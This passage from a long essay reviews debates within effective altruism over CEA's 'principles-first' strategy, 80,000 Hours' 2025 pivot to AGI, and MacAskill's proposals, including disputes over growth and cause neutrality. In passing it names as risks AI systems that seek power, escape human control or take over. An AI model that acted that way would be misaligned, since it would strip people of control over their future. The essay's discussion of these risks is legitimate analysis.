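3. Such AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, either by pursuing goals of its own or by helping a few people seize power.
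4. Very few people are working to prevent this, given the size of the danger.
5. More people could reduce the danger, especially now, while governments and companies are still settling the laws and norms for AI.
6. So an extra person or an extra dollar does more good in AI than in any other cause.
7. So an organisation that accepts the first step should concentrate on AI.

The first step is a moral claim, and anyone who accepts CEA's four principles already accepts most of it. The claims about when this AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, how few people work on it and whether more people would help are empirical. The comparison with other causes is partly moral, because it depends on how much future people and animals count. The conclusion also relies on an unstated empirical claim that an organisation gets more good AI work done by concentrating on AI than by teaching the principles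 to people who may then choose to work on AI.

80,000 Hours (2026) gives nearly the same empirical reasons in its current statement, *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*. It expects AI of this kind by 2040 and possibly much sooner, and says it chose a conservative date so that the page would not become outdated. It estimates that "only a few thousand people" work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues. It lists its moral assumptions separately, including the longtermist view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do.

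Someone can accept this argument without being confident that AGI is near. If only a thousandth as many people work on AI risk as on better-known problems, that gap could justify working on it despite considerable doubt about timing, provided that an extra person can do something useful. That last assumption has the least support. Laws and norms are still unsettled, so the outcome can still change, but this doesn't show that a few thousand more people changing careers would improve it.

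### What 80,000 Hours changed

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that the organisation would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its investment had varied over the years and between programmes. Its view of the timing had since changed. In the post's original wording, 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else, so it wanted to put AI first.

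Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours then set out tentative plans for each of its programmes in *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*.

| Programme | Plan in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years |
| New articles | Only on topics relevant to making AI go well |
| Existing articles | Still online, but with less promotion for topics other than AI |
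| One-to-one advising | A higher bar for applicants who are not mainly interested in AI |
| Job board | Fewer jobs in global health, climate and animal welfare, with more automated selection |
| Headhunting | No change, because it already focused on AI |
| Career guide | Still the first stop for new visitors, perhaps with AI introduced earlier |

The change was largest in what 80,000 Hours published. Its advisers had already been choosing people partly for their interest in AI, so they expected to speak to much the same people as before. The organisation also still cared about issues outside AI safety. It said it would judge work by how much it helps AI go better, rather than by how closely it relates to AI, so an article on engineered pandemics could qualify if AI makes them more likely.

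The most telling thing the organisation kept was its career guide, which Bowerman called mainly "principles-first". It went ahead with a plan to publish the guide as a book, partly to help readers think about their impact in general. The announcement also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. So even after the shift, a newcomer to the site would first find a general case for an effective career, and then a much stronger push towards working on AI.

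### Objections to the shift

Many members of the EA Forum were unhappy, including some who thought the new work was valuable. A commenter called Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI project under a new name and keep at least a lean version of the old service. The existing careers site covered many causes and had gained search rankings and trust over thirteen years of refinement, and smaller organisations could not quickly replace it. Rocky also argued that if AGI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work immediately, including those who doubt that AGI is coming.

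In its reply, 80,000 Hours agreed that such work mattered and that the risk to the wider movement was real. It had considered a separate website and did not rule one out, but said a new site would not settle what to do with its existing staff and website, which did not reflect how urgent it thought the problem was. It also admitted that a narrower focus might lose so much of its usual audience that it did less good even on AI.

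That admission means the shift could fail to achieve its own aim. A medical student with no interest in AI might leave the site at once, when a broader site could have kept her reading and eventually changed her mind. Arden Koehler, who leads the web programme, hoped that urgency would attract new groups such as older professionals, but accepted in the discussion under 80,000 Hours' post that the audience might shrink overall. Koehler thought the shift was still worthwhile because careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience, better informed about AI, could do more good.

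*The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (BiologyTranslated, 2025) describes how the old site's long list of problems, together with career coaching, had led its author from clinical medicine to work on pandemics. BiologyTranslated, who was about to start university, was not sure that the shift to AI was wrong, but objected that it came without warning. A few months' notice, the post argued, would have given organisations such as Probably Good, another careers adviser, time to expand. One reply welcomed the announcement's bluntness because 80,000 Hours had long favoured AI and young people could now judge its advice more easily, which partly persuaded BiologyTranslated. Openness about a preference makes advice easier to judge, but it doesn't help readers who want good advice on another cause.

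#### Does the argument depend on longtermism?

A commenter, zdgroff, questioned the comparison with other causes, arguing that putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism and perhaps "fanaticism", the philosophical view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a near-certain smaller one. Because these views are contestable, zdgroff argued, a general organisation should give some weight to causes that do not depend on them. The commenter added that shorter timelines do not by themselves make AGI more likely to be catastrophic, and that about 30% of people in the EA Survey said they would not have got involved if EA had not focused on their top cause.

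Other commenters found this baffling, because nobody has to be a longtermist, or even an altruist, to want to stop a machine from killing their children. That shows only that reducing the risk is worthwhile, whereas zdgroff's claim was about how it compares with other causes. A person who cares only about humans and animals alive today could take AI risk seriously and still conclude that the next million dollars would do more good in campaigns against factory farming. The comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a million dollars would reduce its probability, and the participants disagreed about both.

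Koehler thought the risk from AGI was high enough that prioritising it did not require fanaticism, though it might require some concern for future beings. Chana Messinger, who had recently moved from CEA to 80,000 Hours, made a different case in the same discussion under 80,000 Hours' post. She still saw great value in general EA work, but she wanted the community to contain organisations that act on what they believe. She also said the decision could put off part of the audience, rest on a wrong estimate of AI risk, or damage the community's intellectual life in the long run.

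#### What if AI progress stalls?

Another commenter worried that if AI levelled off at an impressive but not world-changing stage, the shift could affect 80,000 Hours' credibility for years. Koehler agreed that this was a risk, and said that such an outcome would probably be bad for the organisation's impact but good for the world. Another participant said people seldom mention the opposite possibility, that an organisation would gain credibility by identifying an enormous problem early.

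untanglerfish proposed a practical safeguard. 80,000 Hours could promise in advance to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a named benchmark by 2030. The announcement had said only that staff would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, and that they would have a fairly high threshold for changing it. A public trigger would have reassured people in other causes, and it would also have protected 80,000 Hours from its own incentives. An organisation that has hired AI specialists and built an audience interested in AI will find it harder to conclude later that AI matters less.

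Events soon showed how difficult such a trigger would be to write. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade" on its website. It explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept its strategy, which was reasonable because a danger that arrives in 2033 still justifies work in 2026. But this means "short timelines" was never a single prediction that a missed deadline could refute.

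### Where 80,000 Hours stood in 2026

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours is, if anything, firmer. It says that the existential-scale problems created by advanced AI are the world's most pressing "by a considerable margin", and names power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It still calls itself cause-neutral and says its strategy would change if it stopped believing that AI came first, but it doesn't give the kind of threshold untanglerfish wanted. The organisation had recently grown to 50 staff and planned to hire more, according to a notice coordinated by Koehler (2026).

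80,000 Hours' advice to individuals allows for more uncertainty than its own strategy might suggest. In an interview with its co-founder Benjamin Todd, Qureshi (2026) discussed scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd argued that not everyone should bet on the shortest timeline, because people differ greatly in how much influence they can use now. A senior government official might act at once, while a new graduate might do better to build skills that would be useful if AGI takes longer.

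### CEA's answer, and whether the two strategies conflict

Howie replied for CEA in the discussion under 80,000 Hours' announcement. He wrote that CEA's principles-first approach "remains the same today" and that CEA would keep trying to get more people to put EA principles into practice. He called reducing AI's risks "a critically important cause" and agreed that progress at the necessary scale and speed would require hard trade-offs. He was both sad and excited to see 80,000 Hours go.

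On this account, CEA introduces people to a way of thinking, and 80,000 Hours helps people find jobs if they conclude that AI comes first. People at 80,000 Hours have described a similar division of work. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours said it was glad to see CEA's community building continue, and Koehler argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) that talking about EA ideas and encouraging people to join the community helps with AI too. The 2026 strategy describes its ideal readers as altruistic, impartial, sensitive to scale and committed to finding the truth, much like the people CEA hopes to produce.

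But a division of labour does not determine how much effort should go to each side. If 80,000 Hours is right about AI, CEA might also do more good by moving towards it, unless general community building is an unusually good way of helping with AI. Howie did not say in the comment whether CEA believed it was. A supporter of CEA could reply, as Robinson had, that a broad community adapts better when priorities change. This reply is strongest if there are important surprises ahead and time to respond to them.

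Timing is therefore the main difference between the two strategies. Someone who discovers EA at university may need several years to become useful. If AGI is likely in 2029, CEA's newest recruits will mostly arrive too late to affect how companies build it, whereas an experienced official who changes jobs could help within months. If AGI is likely in the late 2030s, a larger and more thoughtful community could matter a great deal. Two people who agree on every principle, and that AI is the top priority, could still prefer different organisations because they expect AGI at different times.

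### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025, William MacAskill proposed a position between these two in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). He argued that EA should keep its existing causes and also take on the task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well, much of which falls outside AI safety as people usually understand it. He disagreed both with people who now regard EA as a legacy movement that has done its job by spotting AI risk early and with those who want to return to global health, animals and effective giving.

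His list of neglected problems included:

- how AI systems should behave, and when they should refuse instructions;
- whether AI systems can have welfare or deserve rights;
- AI that persuades people or distorts public debate;
- coups that AI makes possible, and the preservation of democracy;
- gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government;
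- the rules for settling and using space.

Technical AI safety already had fellowships, employers and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares, while most of the others had almost no way for newcomers to enter. MacAskill thought these areas also suited people with EA habits of mind, because they are confusing, unfashionable and likely to change quickly.

Under his proposal, perhaps 30% or more of EA's teaching material would cover causes outside AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. About half of EA's public debate online would concern the transition to AGI. About 15% of people would work mainly on the newer areas, rising to 30% or more over time. These figures make his proposal more specific than CEA's commitment to principles.

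MacAskill strongly agreed with "principles-first" as a framing, but feared that people used it as cover for promoting the same causes as before. He compared EA to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back companies in any industry but had recently given about 90% of its places to AI companies, by his estimate. The only primary source he could find put the figure at over 50% for early 2024. An organisation can be open to every field and still concentrate on one. One reader asked for a prominent example of "principles-first" being used as cover. The post contains none, and MacAskill relied on his impressions from conversations.

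He also used the argument from urgency against some of its supporters, saying that universities had probably gone too far in replacing EA groups with AI safety groups. A typical member of a student group is about 20 and needs around three years before contributing to AI safety, so a student recruited in 2025 would start in 2028 at the earliest. That is too late to help much with technical safety if AGI comes very soon, and if it comes later, the problems on his list become relatively more important. He conceded, though, that AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom that EA groups might miss.

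#### Growth or culture

MacAskill differed from CEA on growth as well. He was glad that EA was growing again, but thought that improving its culture was now worth more than adding money and people. In a footnote he borrowed a standard formula from economics:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here V is the good that EA does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α, which he put below 0.5 for work on existential risk, measures how much money matters relative to labour. A 10% improvement in A raises V by 10%, so the same improvement does more good in absolute terms when EA has more money and people. He expected billions of dollars in new donations from people whose shares in AI companies had risen in value.

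But the formula alone is no reason to favour culture, because increasing K and L by 10% each also raises V by 10%. The case for culture depends on it being easier or faster to improve, and on diminishing returns to extra resources. MacAskill believed both, since recruitment and fundraising take years, but he offered no measure of A and doubted that metrics suit this kind of work. An organisation following his advice would find it harder than CEA does to show whether it was succeeding.

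### Objections to MacAskill's proposal

Many commenters liked the proposal. Claire Zabel, who had suggested in 2022 that outreach on existential risk should put less emphasis on EA, agreed in a comment on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the shift away from EA had since gone too far. But she thought that many of the people who had gone quiet in EA circles still held its values and were busy working on AI.

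Nick Laing doubted that EA was adrift. GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, charities that began within EA were growing, and campaigns against factory farming were making progress. Laing argued that a movement can do a great deal of good without constant new ideas, and that it can waste hard-won expertise by urging people to move to the next cause too soon. MacAskill replied that EA is about whether people are doing the most good, not just a lot of good. He expected more change in the next two decades than in the previous two centuries, and thought it would be surprising if today's priorities remained right throughout.

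Several people questioned whether extra effort on the new problems would help. One was sympathetic but pointed out that the fields had few mentors and little feedback, so newcomers could easily do nothing useful or send a field in a bad direction. They added that the rare people with good enough judgement would also be valuable in AI safety. MacAskill had partly conceded this, writing that most people should pursue other careers for now and consider switching later.

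Wei Dai went further and thought that some of the problems might be impossible to solve without pausing AI development for decades. Judging whether an AI is conscious, for instance, may require answers that philosophers have sought for centuries. A community whose jobs and status depended on having promising solutions might then resist the necessary pause. MacAskill, who also supported slowing down, answered that short delays would bring most of the benefit. If value rises with the logarithm of the time available, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty.

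Wei Dai responded that this may not hold when several problems all need solving. In an example built on Dai's formula, the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 88% after twenty, so the first decade helps more than the second. With four independent problems of this kind, the chance of solving all of them goes from 6% to 32% to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. Short delays are still valuable in this example, but even after ten years there is a 68% chance that at least one problem remains unsolved.

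People who expect AI to take over unless someone prevents it had another reason for doubt, since democracy and space law will not matter if humans have lost control. A commenter replied with an example in which there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's potential anyway. The chance of a very good future is then 1%. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to about 30%. MacAskill agreed, but noted that the result depends on the numbers. If a future without takeover would achieve half of its potential value, eliminating the risk of takeover does better than halving both dangers, though it is probably much harder.

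At the opposite extreme, one commenter put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%, arguing that current language models lack humans' ability to learn from a few examples and adapt to new problems. Another replied that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, had risen within months from under 10% to 29%. Later models have scored far above 29%, which favours the reply. A strategy that treats AGI as practically impossible now looks much riskier than one that prepares for it, though a high score on one benchmark doesn't establish that AGI is close.

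A researcher working on gradual disempowerment worried that EA tends to attract consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and often think in terms of individuals. Questions about culture and institutions may need other starting points, so the researcher would not want to double the number of people in these fields if the newcomers all leaned consequentialist. MacAskill replied that EA should not be the only hub, but that almost nobody else was doing the work. Another commenter disagreed, saying that AI ethicists outside EA had studied problems such as AI's effect on democracy for years.

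The objection closest to CEA's position came from a commenter who agreed that the new problems deserved far more discussion, but thought that a principles-first movement works better when people can see the same principles leading to different causes. The commenter would be concerned if more than 50–60% of the discussion were about AI. MacAskill's target of about half for online debate falls just within that limit.

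## The criticism that the principles mask a preference for AI and for growth

MacAskill worried that people use "principles-first" as cover for promoting the same old causes. CEA's critics more often worry about the opposite, that the phrase makes an organisation with a preference for AI sound neutral. Other critics care less about which cause CEA favours, and think it now puts recruitment ahead of the principles. These complaints often appear in the same post, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

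- The charge of concealment is that newcomers hear EA described as an open question by people who already favour an answer. For this to be true, CEA would need to have a preference, the preference would have to affect what newcomers see, and newcomers would need to have no easy way of learning about it.
- The charge of closure is that people in EA have stopped asking which cause does the most good. Nobody has to be hiding anything. It would be true if new arguments no longer changed what people work on, or if those who reached unusual answers tended to leave.
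- The charge about growth is that CEA pursues bigger numbers at the expense of the principles. It would be true if CEA gave up things that help people think well in order to hit its targets.

An organisation can be guilty of one of these without the others. 80,000 Hours has said openly since 2025 that it puts AI first, so it isn't hiding its preference, but a critic could still say that it treats the question of which cause to prioritise as settled.

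### What newcomers can find out

In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, one participant makes the concealment charge bluntly, arguing that EA's most influential people have always focused on AI and that its institutions have long pushed others to do the same.

CEA does have a preference for AI, and it affects what newcomers see. Robinson said in 2024 that AI safety got more attention than any other cause, partly because of the views of staff and funders. According to a commenter on CEA's 2025 strategy, CEA says its cause-specific material is roughly 50% on existential risk (especially AI and pandemics), 20% on global development, 15% on animal welfare and 15% on other causes.

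These facts are public, so "concealment" is too strong a word for CEA as a whole. But CEA wrote *Moderation and Content*, its page on how it represents causes, for engaged members of the community, and newcomers need the information more. Someone who has spent five years in EA already knows that CEA leans towards existential risk and can allow for it, whereas a student in the first week of an introductory course probably can't.

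CEA's measure of success is harder to see from outside. *CEA is growing again* counts people as "actualizing impact" if they took part in CEA's programmes during the previous three years and now hold a high-impact job, which CEA identifies from public LinkedIn data. The founder of another organisation supporting EA groups remarked that CEA can count participants as successes only if they take jobs from a particular set. That founder planned to judge events mainly by whether attendees raised good objections and taught the founder something important.

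Any organisation measuring whether its work leads to good careers has to decide which careers are good. CEA acknowledges that its measure leaves out donations and less recognisable jobs, and it doesn't claim to have caused every career change it counts. But the report doesn't list the jobs that qualify. If CEA published the list, or just the share of qualifying jobs in each cause, readers could see how much its measure of success depends on AI jobs.

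### Besceli's case against CEA's stewardship

The fullest criticism came from Harri Besceli on 28 May 2026, in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026). Besceli worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and managed its Community Building Grants programme from 2018. He returned to community building in 2025 as a fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund and left in March 2026. He supports principles-first stewardship but thinks CEA is practising something else. He drew on CEA's public strategy, not inside information, and called his views "strongly stated, weakly held".

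He started from the common description of EA as a question, not an ideology. On that view, EA could be dying even as it gained members every year, if its members stopped asking how to do the most good and just followed established routes into approved jobs. He thought this was happening, and pointed to long-standing members who call themselves "EA-adjacent", former leaders who disown the movement, and a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology.

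Besceli thought that pursuing growth was a large part of the cause. CEA's strategy had called growth "Community Building 101", but he associated that attitude with start-ups, and noted that CEA and 80,000 Hours had both taken part in Y Combinator. A start-up can aim for revenue, but the good that a community does is harder to count, so community builders count something else, such as career changes. Once people try hard to increase such a measure, it stops being a good guide to what they cared about, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

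#### Grants and career advice

Besceli's best example comes from his own time managing the grants programme. His team judged local groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially impactful roles, and the results affected whether a group got more money. Group organisers also gave members career advice, so they had a financial reason to recommend the careers that CEA would recognise. Besceli compared them to a university careers counsellor who keeps the job only if students enter certain professions.

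Besceli now considers this a mistake. His account of it is the strongest evidence in his post, because he ran the programme and is criticising his own decisions. It shows that organisers had a bad incentive, but he said he found it hard to tell what effect the incentive had. He thought funders still often evaluated groups this way, but did not know. An organiser from the EA group in Lund replied that the group pursued many goals besides career changes, and that CEA's resource centre recommends critical reading to new organisers.

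#### How a community can narrow without excluding anyone

Besceli's argument about selection doesn't depend on grants. He distinguished EA's principles from its common conclusions, such as the importance of AI safety, and from its habits of thought, such as a liking for numbers and economic models. A nurse who wants to help others as much as possible but distrusts cost-effectiveness estimates may share all of the principles and still strike people in EA as less "aligned". She might then get fewer opportunities, feel less at home and eventually stop coming. Her absence would make the group a little more uniform, so the next person like her would feel more out of place.

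Growth can speed this up, because people who already agree with EA's conclusions are easier to recruit and keep. Besceli credited CEA for measures that counter this, including contests for the best criticism of EA and conference admissions based on principles, but he thought of them as patches. It is also hard for an admissions team to tell someone who understands the principles from someone who has read the right books and learned the vocabulary.

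#### Saying what the outreach is for

Besceli also questioned why CEA wants growth. One possible reason is that people do more good when they apply EA's principles, and another is that the causes EA recommends, AI safety in particular, need more workers. If the second is the real motive, he wrote, it would be more honest to recruit for those causes directly.

A third possibility is that someone can sincerely run a general programme partly for the sake of AI. Koehler has argued that teaching EA's ideas is a good way to help AI go well, because people who think carefully about impact make better choices within the field. Someone who believes this would have to say so to be honest, but wouldn't have to replace the programme with an AI course.

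Besceli had a related complaint, that CEA's communications treated FTX as damage to EA's brand. He thought members had good reason for losing some of their trust in EA's leaders, who had celebrated Bankman-Fried. Zach and Oscar wanted messages about EA to be "honest and positive", and Besceli asked what happens when a relevant truth isn't positive. Félix Dorn, a communications professional, answered that people who have just heard of EA want to know whether it can help them have an impact, and don't yet care about its faults. That is a fair reason to keep an introduction short, but a weaker reason to leave out the preferences of the people giving career advice, since a newcomer might act on that advice.

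#### A different test

Besceli proposed that, instead of focusing on growth, a steward should ask whether EA is "a place that embodies and nurtures EA principles", and take seriously the possibility that it is not. CEA would study whether members and organisations apply the principles, and would count good debate as a form of success. It would first try to build something that experienced members want to belong to. It would also look for people who share the principles but have different assumptions about the world.

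He admitted that this kind of success is much harder to measure, and offered no way to measure it. Gemma, a volunteer organiser on the board of EA UK, suggested in the comments that a group could ask members how many people in EA they would feel comfortable consulting about a donation or a career change, and how confidently they could explain their reasoning to friends outside EA. She also suggested asking what would be left if the organiser stopped work tomorrow. A group could collect these answers without deciding in advance which careers are best, though none of them directly measures truth-seeking.

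### Replies from CEA and others

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work on growth, replied that reasonable people could weigh the tradeoffs differently. In her view, EA's openness matters, but "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone", and metrics help CEA see whether people are acting. She asked readers to send evidence of where CEA was harming the community's health.

This is a reasonable request, but CEA is in a much better position than its critics to collect that evidence. James Herbert offered the best data, citing the 2024 EA Survey. Overall satisfaction had been stable, and people thought they were about equally likely to stay regardless of when they joined, but those who joined earlier were less satisfied. Another commenter pointed out that CEA adopted its growth strategy too late for the survey to capture much of its effect. Such a survey also tends to miss people who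 have already left. The 2024 results give some support to Besceli's claim about long-standing members and very little to his claim that EA is dying.

Richard Chappell agreed with Besceli that growth is good only if EA is working well, but pointed out that if it is working well, forgoing growth would be extremely bad. The point is easier to see in symbols. Let p be the chance that EA works well, G the good that growth would then do, and H the harm it would do otherwise. Growth is worth pursuing when

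pG > (1 − p)H

If G and H are equal, p only has to be above 50%. Chappell is optimistic about EA, so he sees a large downside to caution. But the formula treats p as fixed, and Besceli's argument about selection implies that p falls as CEA pursues growth. Chappell and Besceli could therefore agree about how healthy EA is today and still disagree about how fast it should grow.

#### Whether experienced members have left or only moved

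Koehler thought EA had gone through a fallow period after FTX and had since recovered. The long-standing members she knows spend less time on the Forum and in local groups, but they still work on important problems, donate, and talk to each other about how to do the most good. Buck, a veteran member, wrote that he avoids the Forum because he finds it full of bad criticism, not because he dislikes EA. Another commenter wrote that experienced members often get their community from friends, colleagues and shared offices, which are not open to everyone.

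These replies are good evidence that experienced people have not given up on EA, but they are less reassuring about newcomers. If much of the best discussion now takes place among friends and colleagues, newcomers may hear the community's conclusions without the arguments and doubts that led to them.

Koehler also conceded that expecting advanced AI soon leaves less time for debate and makes EA feel less like a question. She found this sad but legitimate, because EA has always been about doing good as well as thinking about it. If AGI is three years away, she is surely right that people can't spend two of them comparing causes. But people in EA disagree about few things more than how soon AGI will arrive, and a community that cuts back on debate may find it harder to notice if its timeline is wrong.

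#### The science teacher

Tristan Katz rejected Besceli's starting point, arguing that EA has always meant answering the question and acting on the answer. Katz compared community builders to science teachers, who explain how cells work or why greenhouse gases warm the planet while encouraging students to question things. In Katz's view, nobody minds if such a teacher also encourages students to become climate scientists. Katz also said that organisers in Switzerland still ask newcomers to compare causes for themselves.

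Euan McLean asked whether EA's answers deserve as much confidence as cell biology. Katz said no, and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer match. Arepo, who had criticised Robinson's statement in 2024, replied that the main arguments about existential risk fall well short of that standard and that economists vigorously dispute them. Ben West, CEA's former interim head, questioned how orthodox some of those economists are, quoting Robin Hanson's claim that AI will make the world economy double every few months or faster.

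The analogy works better for some of EA's answers than for others. Researchers have tested malaria nets in trials, and an organiser can teach the results much as a biology teacher would. The risk from AI systems that don't exist yet is harder to test. How much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's is not a scientific finding, though it can decide which cause comes first. Biology teachers also don't normally lose funding when their students choose chemistry, but Besceli's grants programme gave organisers roughly that incentive.

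An ethics teacher might be a better model. She can tell students what she believes, but she should also show them where her conclusion depends on a disputed premise. The organiser from Lund gave an example of a premise that EA material doesn't discuss. 80,000 Hours' new book says that preventing the end of civilisation is a strong candidate for the best way to help future generations, since otherwise they would never exist. That assumes it is bad for people if they never come into existence, or at least that the world is worse without them. Many people reject both ideas and would need a different argument for putting extinction prevention first. The conclusion may still be right, but a reader who doesn't notice the assumption hasn't had much chance to question it.

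### Whether the question is still open

A year before Besceli, Matt Reardon accused the whole movement of closure in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (Mjreard, 2025). He saw people and organisations dropping the EA name and describing themselves only as working on AI safety. He thought this was sometimes reasonable, since a group that wants broad alliances may have good reason to avoid a niche label. But he feared that people would forget why they had gone into AI safety.

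He thought this could happen gradually. An organisation leaves out the moral philosophy so that it can hire talented people who would find it off-putting. It works on less important questions to gain credibility that it plans to use on extinction risk later. By then, many of its staff may never have cared about extinction risk, and its founders may have got used to talking as if they didn't. Reardon compared this to politicians who begin as idealists and make one compromise after another.

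His evidence was mostly anecdotal. He described a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, but said that he had fictionalised the story. He also criticised BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, for a summary reading that covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before what he considered the real risks. He had more than once met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware of existential risk. If this is common, supporters of recruiting directly for AI safety should take into account that people can join the field without learning about the problem that EA's funders had in mind.

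*The Soul of EA is in Trouble* also responds to the defence that community builders had always, to some degree, measured success by how many people moved into AI careers, and that their new openness about AI was simply honest. Reardon replied that their real aim had arguably been for people to do the most good. If so, the process of choosing a cause had value, because someone with a gift for animal advocacy might do more good there than in AI, and a newcomer might find a mistake in the argument for AI.

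#### Koehler's answer

Reardon's clearest example was 80,000 Hours, which he accused of declaring the analysis finished. Koehler shared some of his worries but thought he had misdescribed her organisation. She replied that every organisation has to aim at something more specific than "the good". 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes in several causes and now aims at making AGI go well, but she said it chose both as means to the same end.

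She said the organisation's web team's strategy was to make readers more aware of AI, teach them to think in terms of impartiality and scale, and improve their career position. She accepted that this would make the site more complicated and lose some readers. She also said that Niel Bowerman, by then chief executive, had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups, the welfare of digital minds, and systems that escape human control.

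Koehler's examples show that 80,000 Hours is still thinking hard, but about a narrower question. Weeks of comparing AI-assisted coups with digital welfare could greatly change its advice but would never lead it to recommend malaria nets. Reardon said the central issue for him was whether an organisation puts the process or the conclusion first. He asked who was left to put the process first, now that even 80,000 Hours had chosen the conclusion. CEA is the obvious candidate, so it matters more than it did in 2024 whether "principles-first" describes what CEA does.

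#### A new name for cause neutrality

One critic of Robinson's 2024 statement thought CEA had renamed what people used to call cause neutrality "principles-first" and carried on as before. The critic argued that running EA Global counted as principles-first merely because the conference covers several causes, and that nothing in the plan rewarded people for upholding the principles or held anyone accountable for violating them. A defender replied that the new name was at least less confusing, and that supporting many causes might promote the principles indirectly. The critic wanted CEA to explain how, and asked what a bad principles-first strategy would look like.

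That is a useful question, because a strategy that no conduct could violate would not guide anyone. CEA partly answered it in 2026 by refusing to give Manifund a platform, which showed that it was prepared to penalise another organisation. But the dispute was about integrity, which was not on Robinson's list of four principles. CEA has not similarly penalised an organisation for ignoring scale or defending a favourite cause against the evidence, and it's hard to see how it could without becoming the kind of authority it says it doesn't want to be.

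Some evidence suggests that the wider community still asks the question. One reply to Besceli noted that five of the six highest-rated posts then on the Forum were about criticism of EA, global health or animal welfare. Another mentioned EA's recent move from preventing AI catastrophes towards making a future with AI go well. Both are weak evidence, since the first is a snapshot of a single page and the second is a shift within work on AI. But they do not fit the strongest version of the charge, that everyone has already settled on an answer.

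### Whether growth weakens the principles

Members had raised the problem of growth when CEA published its strategy in 2025. Chris Leong worried about how well newcomers would learn the principles. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, was more concerned about existing members, who can feel that the movement is drifting away from them when many people who know little about EA join. After FTX, he would have expected CEA to put more effort into improving governance and giving a frank account of what had gone wrong.

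McCurdy replied under Robinson and Howie's post that CEA wanted moderate growth and was not trying to maximise it. She said that growth also included keeping existing members and helping them become more involved, and that she was actively fighting to rule out growing by lowering admission standards. Nanda accepted much of this, and said that CEA's other description of the strategy, "building sustainable momentum", conveyed it far better than "growth".

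She also conceded that she worried growth might get too much attention by accident, because CEA's programmes already suited growth better than they suited work on reputation or fundraising. In February 2026, Zach and Oscar reported that growth had probably received more of CEA's attention than any other part of the strategy, and gave the same explanation.

McCurdy described the internal changes in *Growing requires growth* (McCurdy, 2026), where she also announced that she was leaving CEA. Some teams had previously thought they should meet about 80% of their goals, and others had no goals. CEA now set "must-hit" targets, which staff were supposed to go to great lengths to meet. To staff the growth work, McCurdy took a lot of capacity from the team that supports local groups. She wrote that the team suffered as a result, but she still thought the tradeoff was right.

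This is the best evidence for the charge about growth. CEA gave less support to local groups, where people can discuss EA's ideas face to face over months, so that it could build a system for measuring and increasing engagement. But CEA says that it kept the admissions bar for EA Global where it was, and it held back marketing for its board of job and training opportunities because the service wasn't ready for more users. Both choices are evidence that it cared about more than numbers.

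CEA also checks quality by asking people who attend its events what impactful actions they have taken. Their answers can show whether an event was useful to them, but are little evidence of whether they reason better or have seriously considered a cause they didn't already favour. Richard Ngo's further objection to judging student groups by job placements was that EA might become mainly a source of recruits for Anthropic. If he is right, the number of impressive jobs could rise even as the outcome Besceli fears comes about.

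### Complaints from outside AI

Some of the criticism comes from people who joined because of global poverty. *The sad decline of effective altruism* is by someone who found Giving What We Can when it was a Facebook group with an unfinished website, and who was among the first to pledge 10%. At that time, EA meant giving to the global poor and following GiveWell's charity rankings. In *I am sad*, a critic argues more harshly that a movement about effective charity has become one about AGI, and has probably alienated many of its former supporters and put off people who would have liked the original. The critic expects that AGI won't arrive on schedule and thinks EA has nearly destroyed its credibility.

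Outsiders have also appealed to EA's origins. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) notes that saving a life costs about 180 times less in the world's poorest countries than in the United States or Britain. Someone who came to EA because of that figure could easily see a conference full of talks about AI as a broken promise.

The claim that AI has crowded out other causes is a stronger one. It means that work on poverty and animals gets fewer resources than it would have if EA had never taken up AI. If AI brought its own donors and recruits, the other causes could lose much of their share of the conversation without losing any money. One participant in a discussion of this problem listed so many current openings outside AI, including more than a hundred jobs, that newcomers might find them as overwhelming as newcomers did in 2021.

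Attention is harder to replace than money, however, because time at a meeting is limited. Another participant suggested that when AI seemed less urgent, people who favoured it had time to explore other causes. Now that they expect dangerous systems soon, discussing animals or poverty can feel like a burden to them. A newcomer who cares about malaria might then find plenty of jobs to apply for, but fewer people at an EA event who want to talk about that work.

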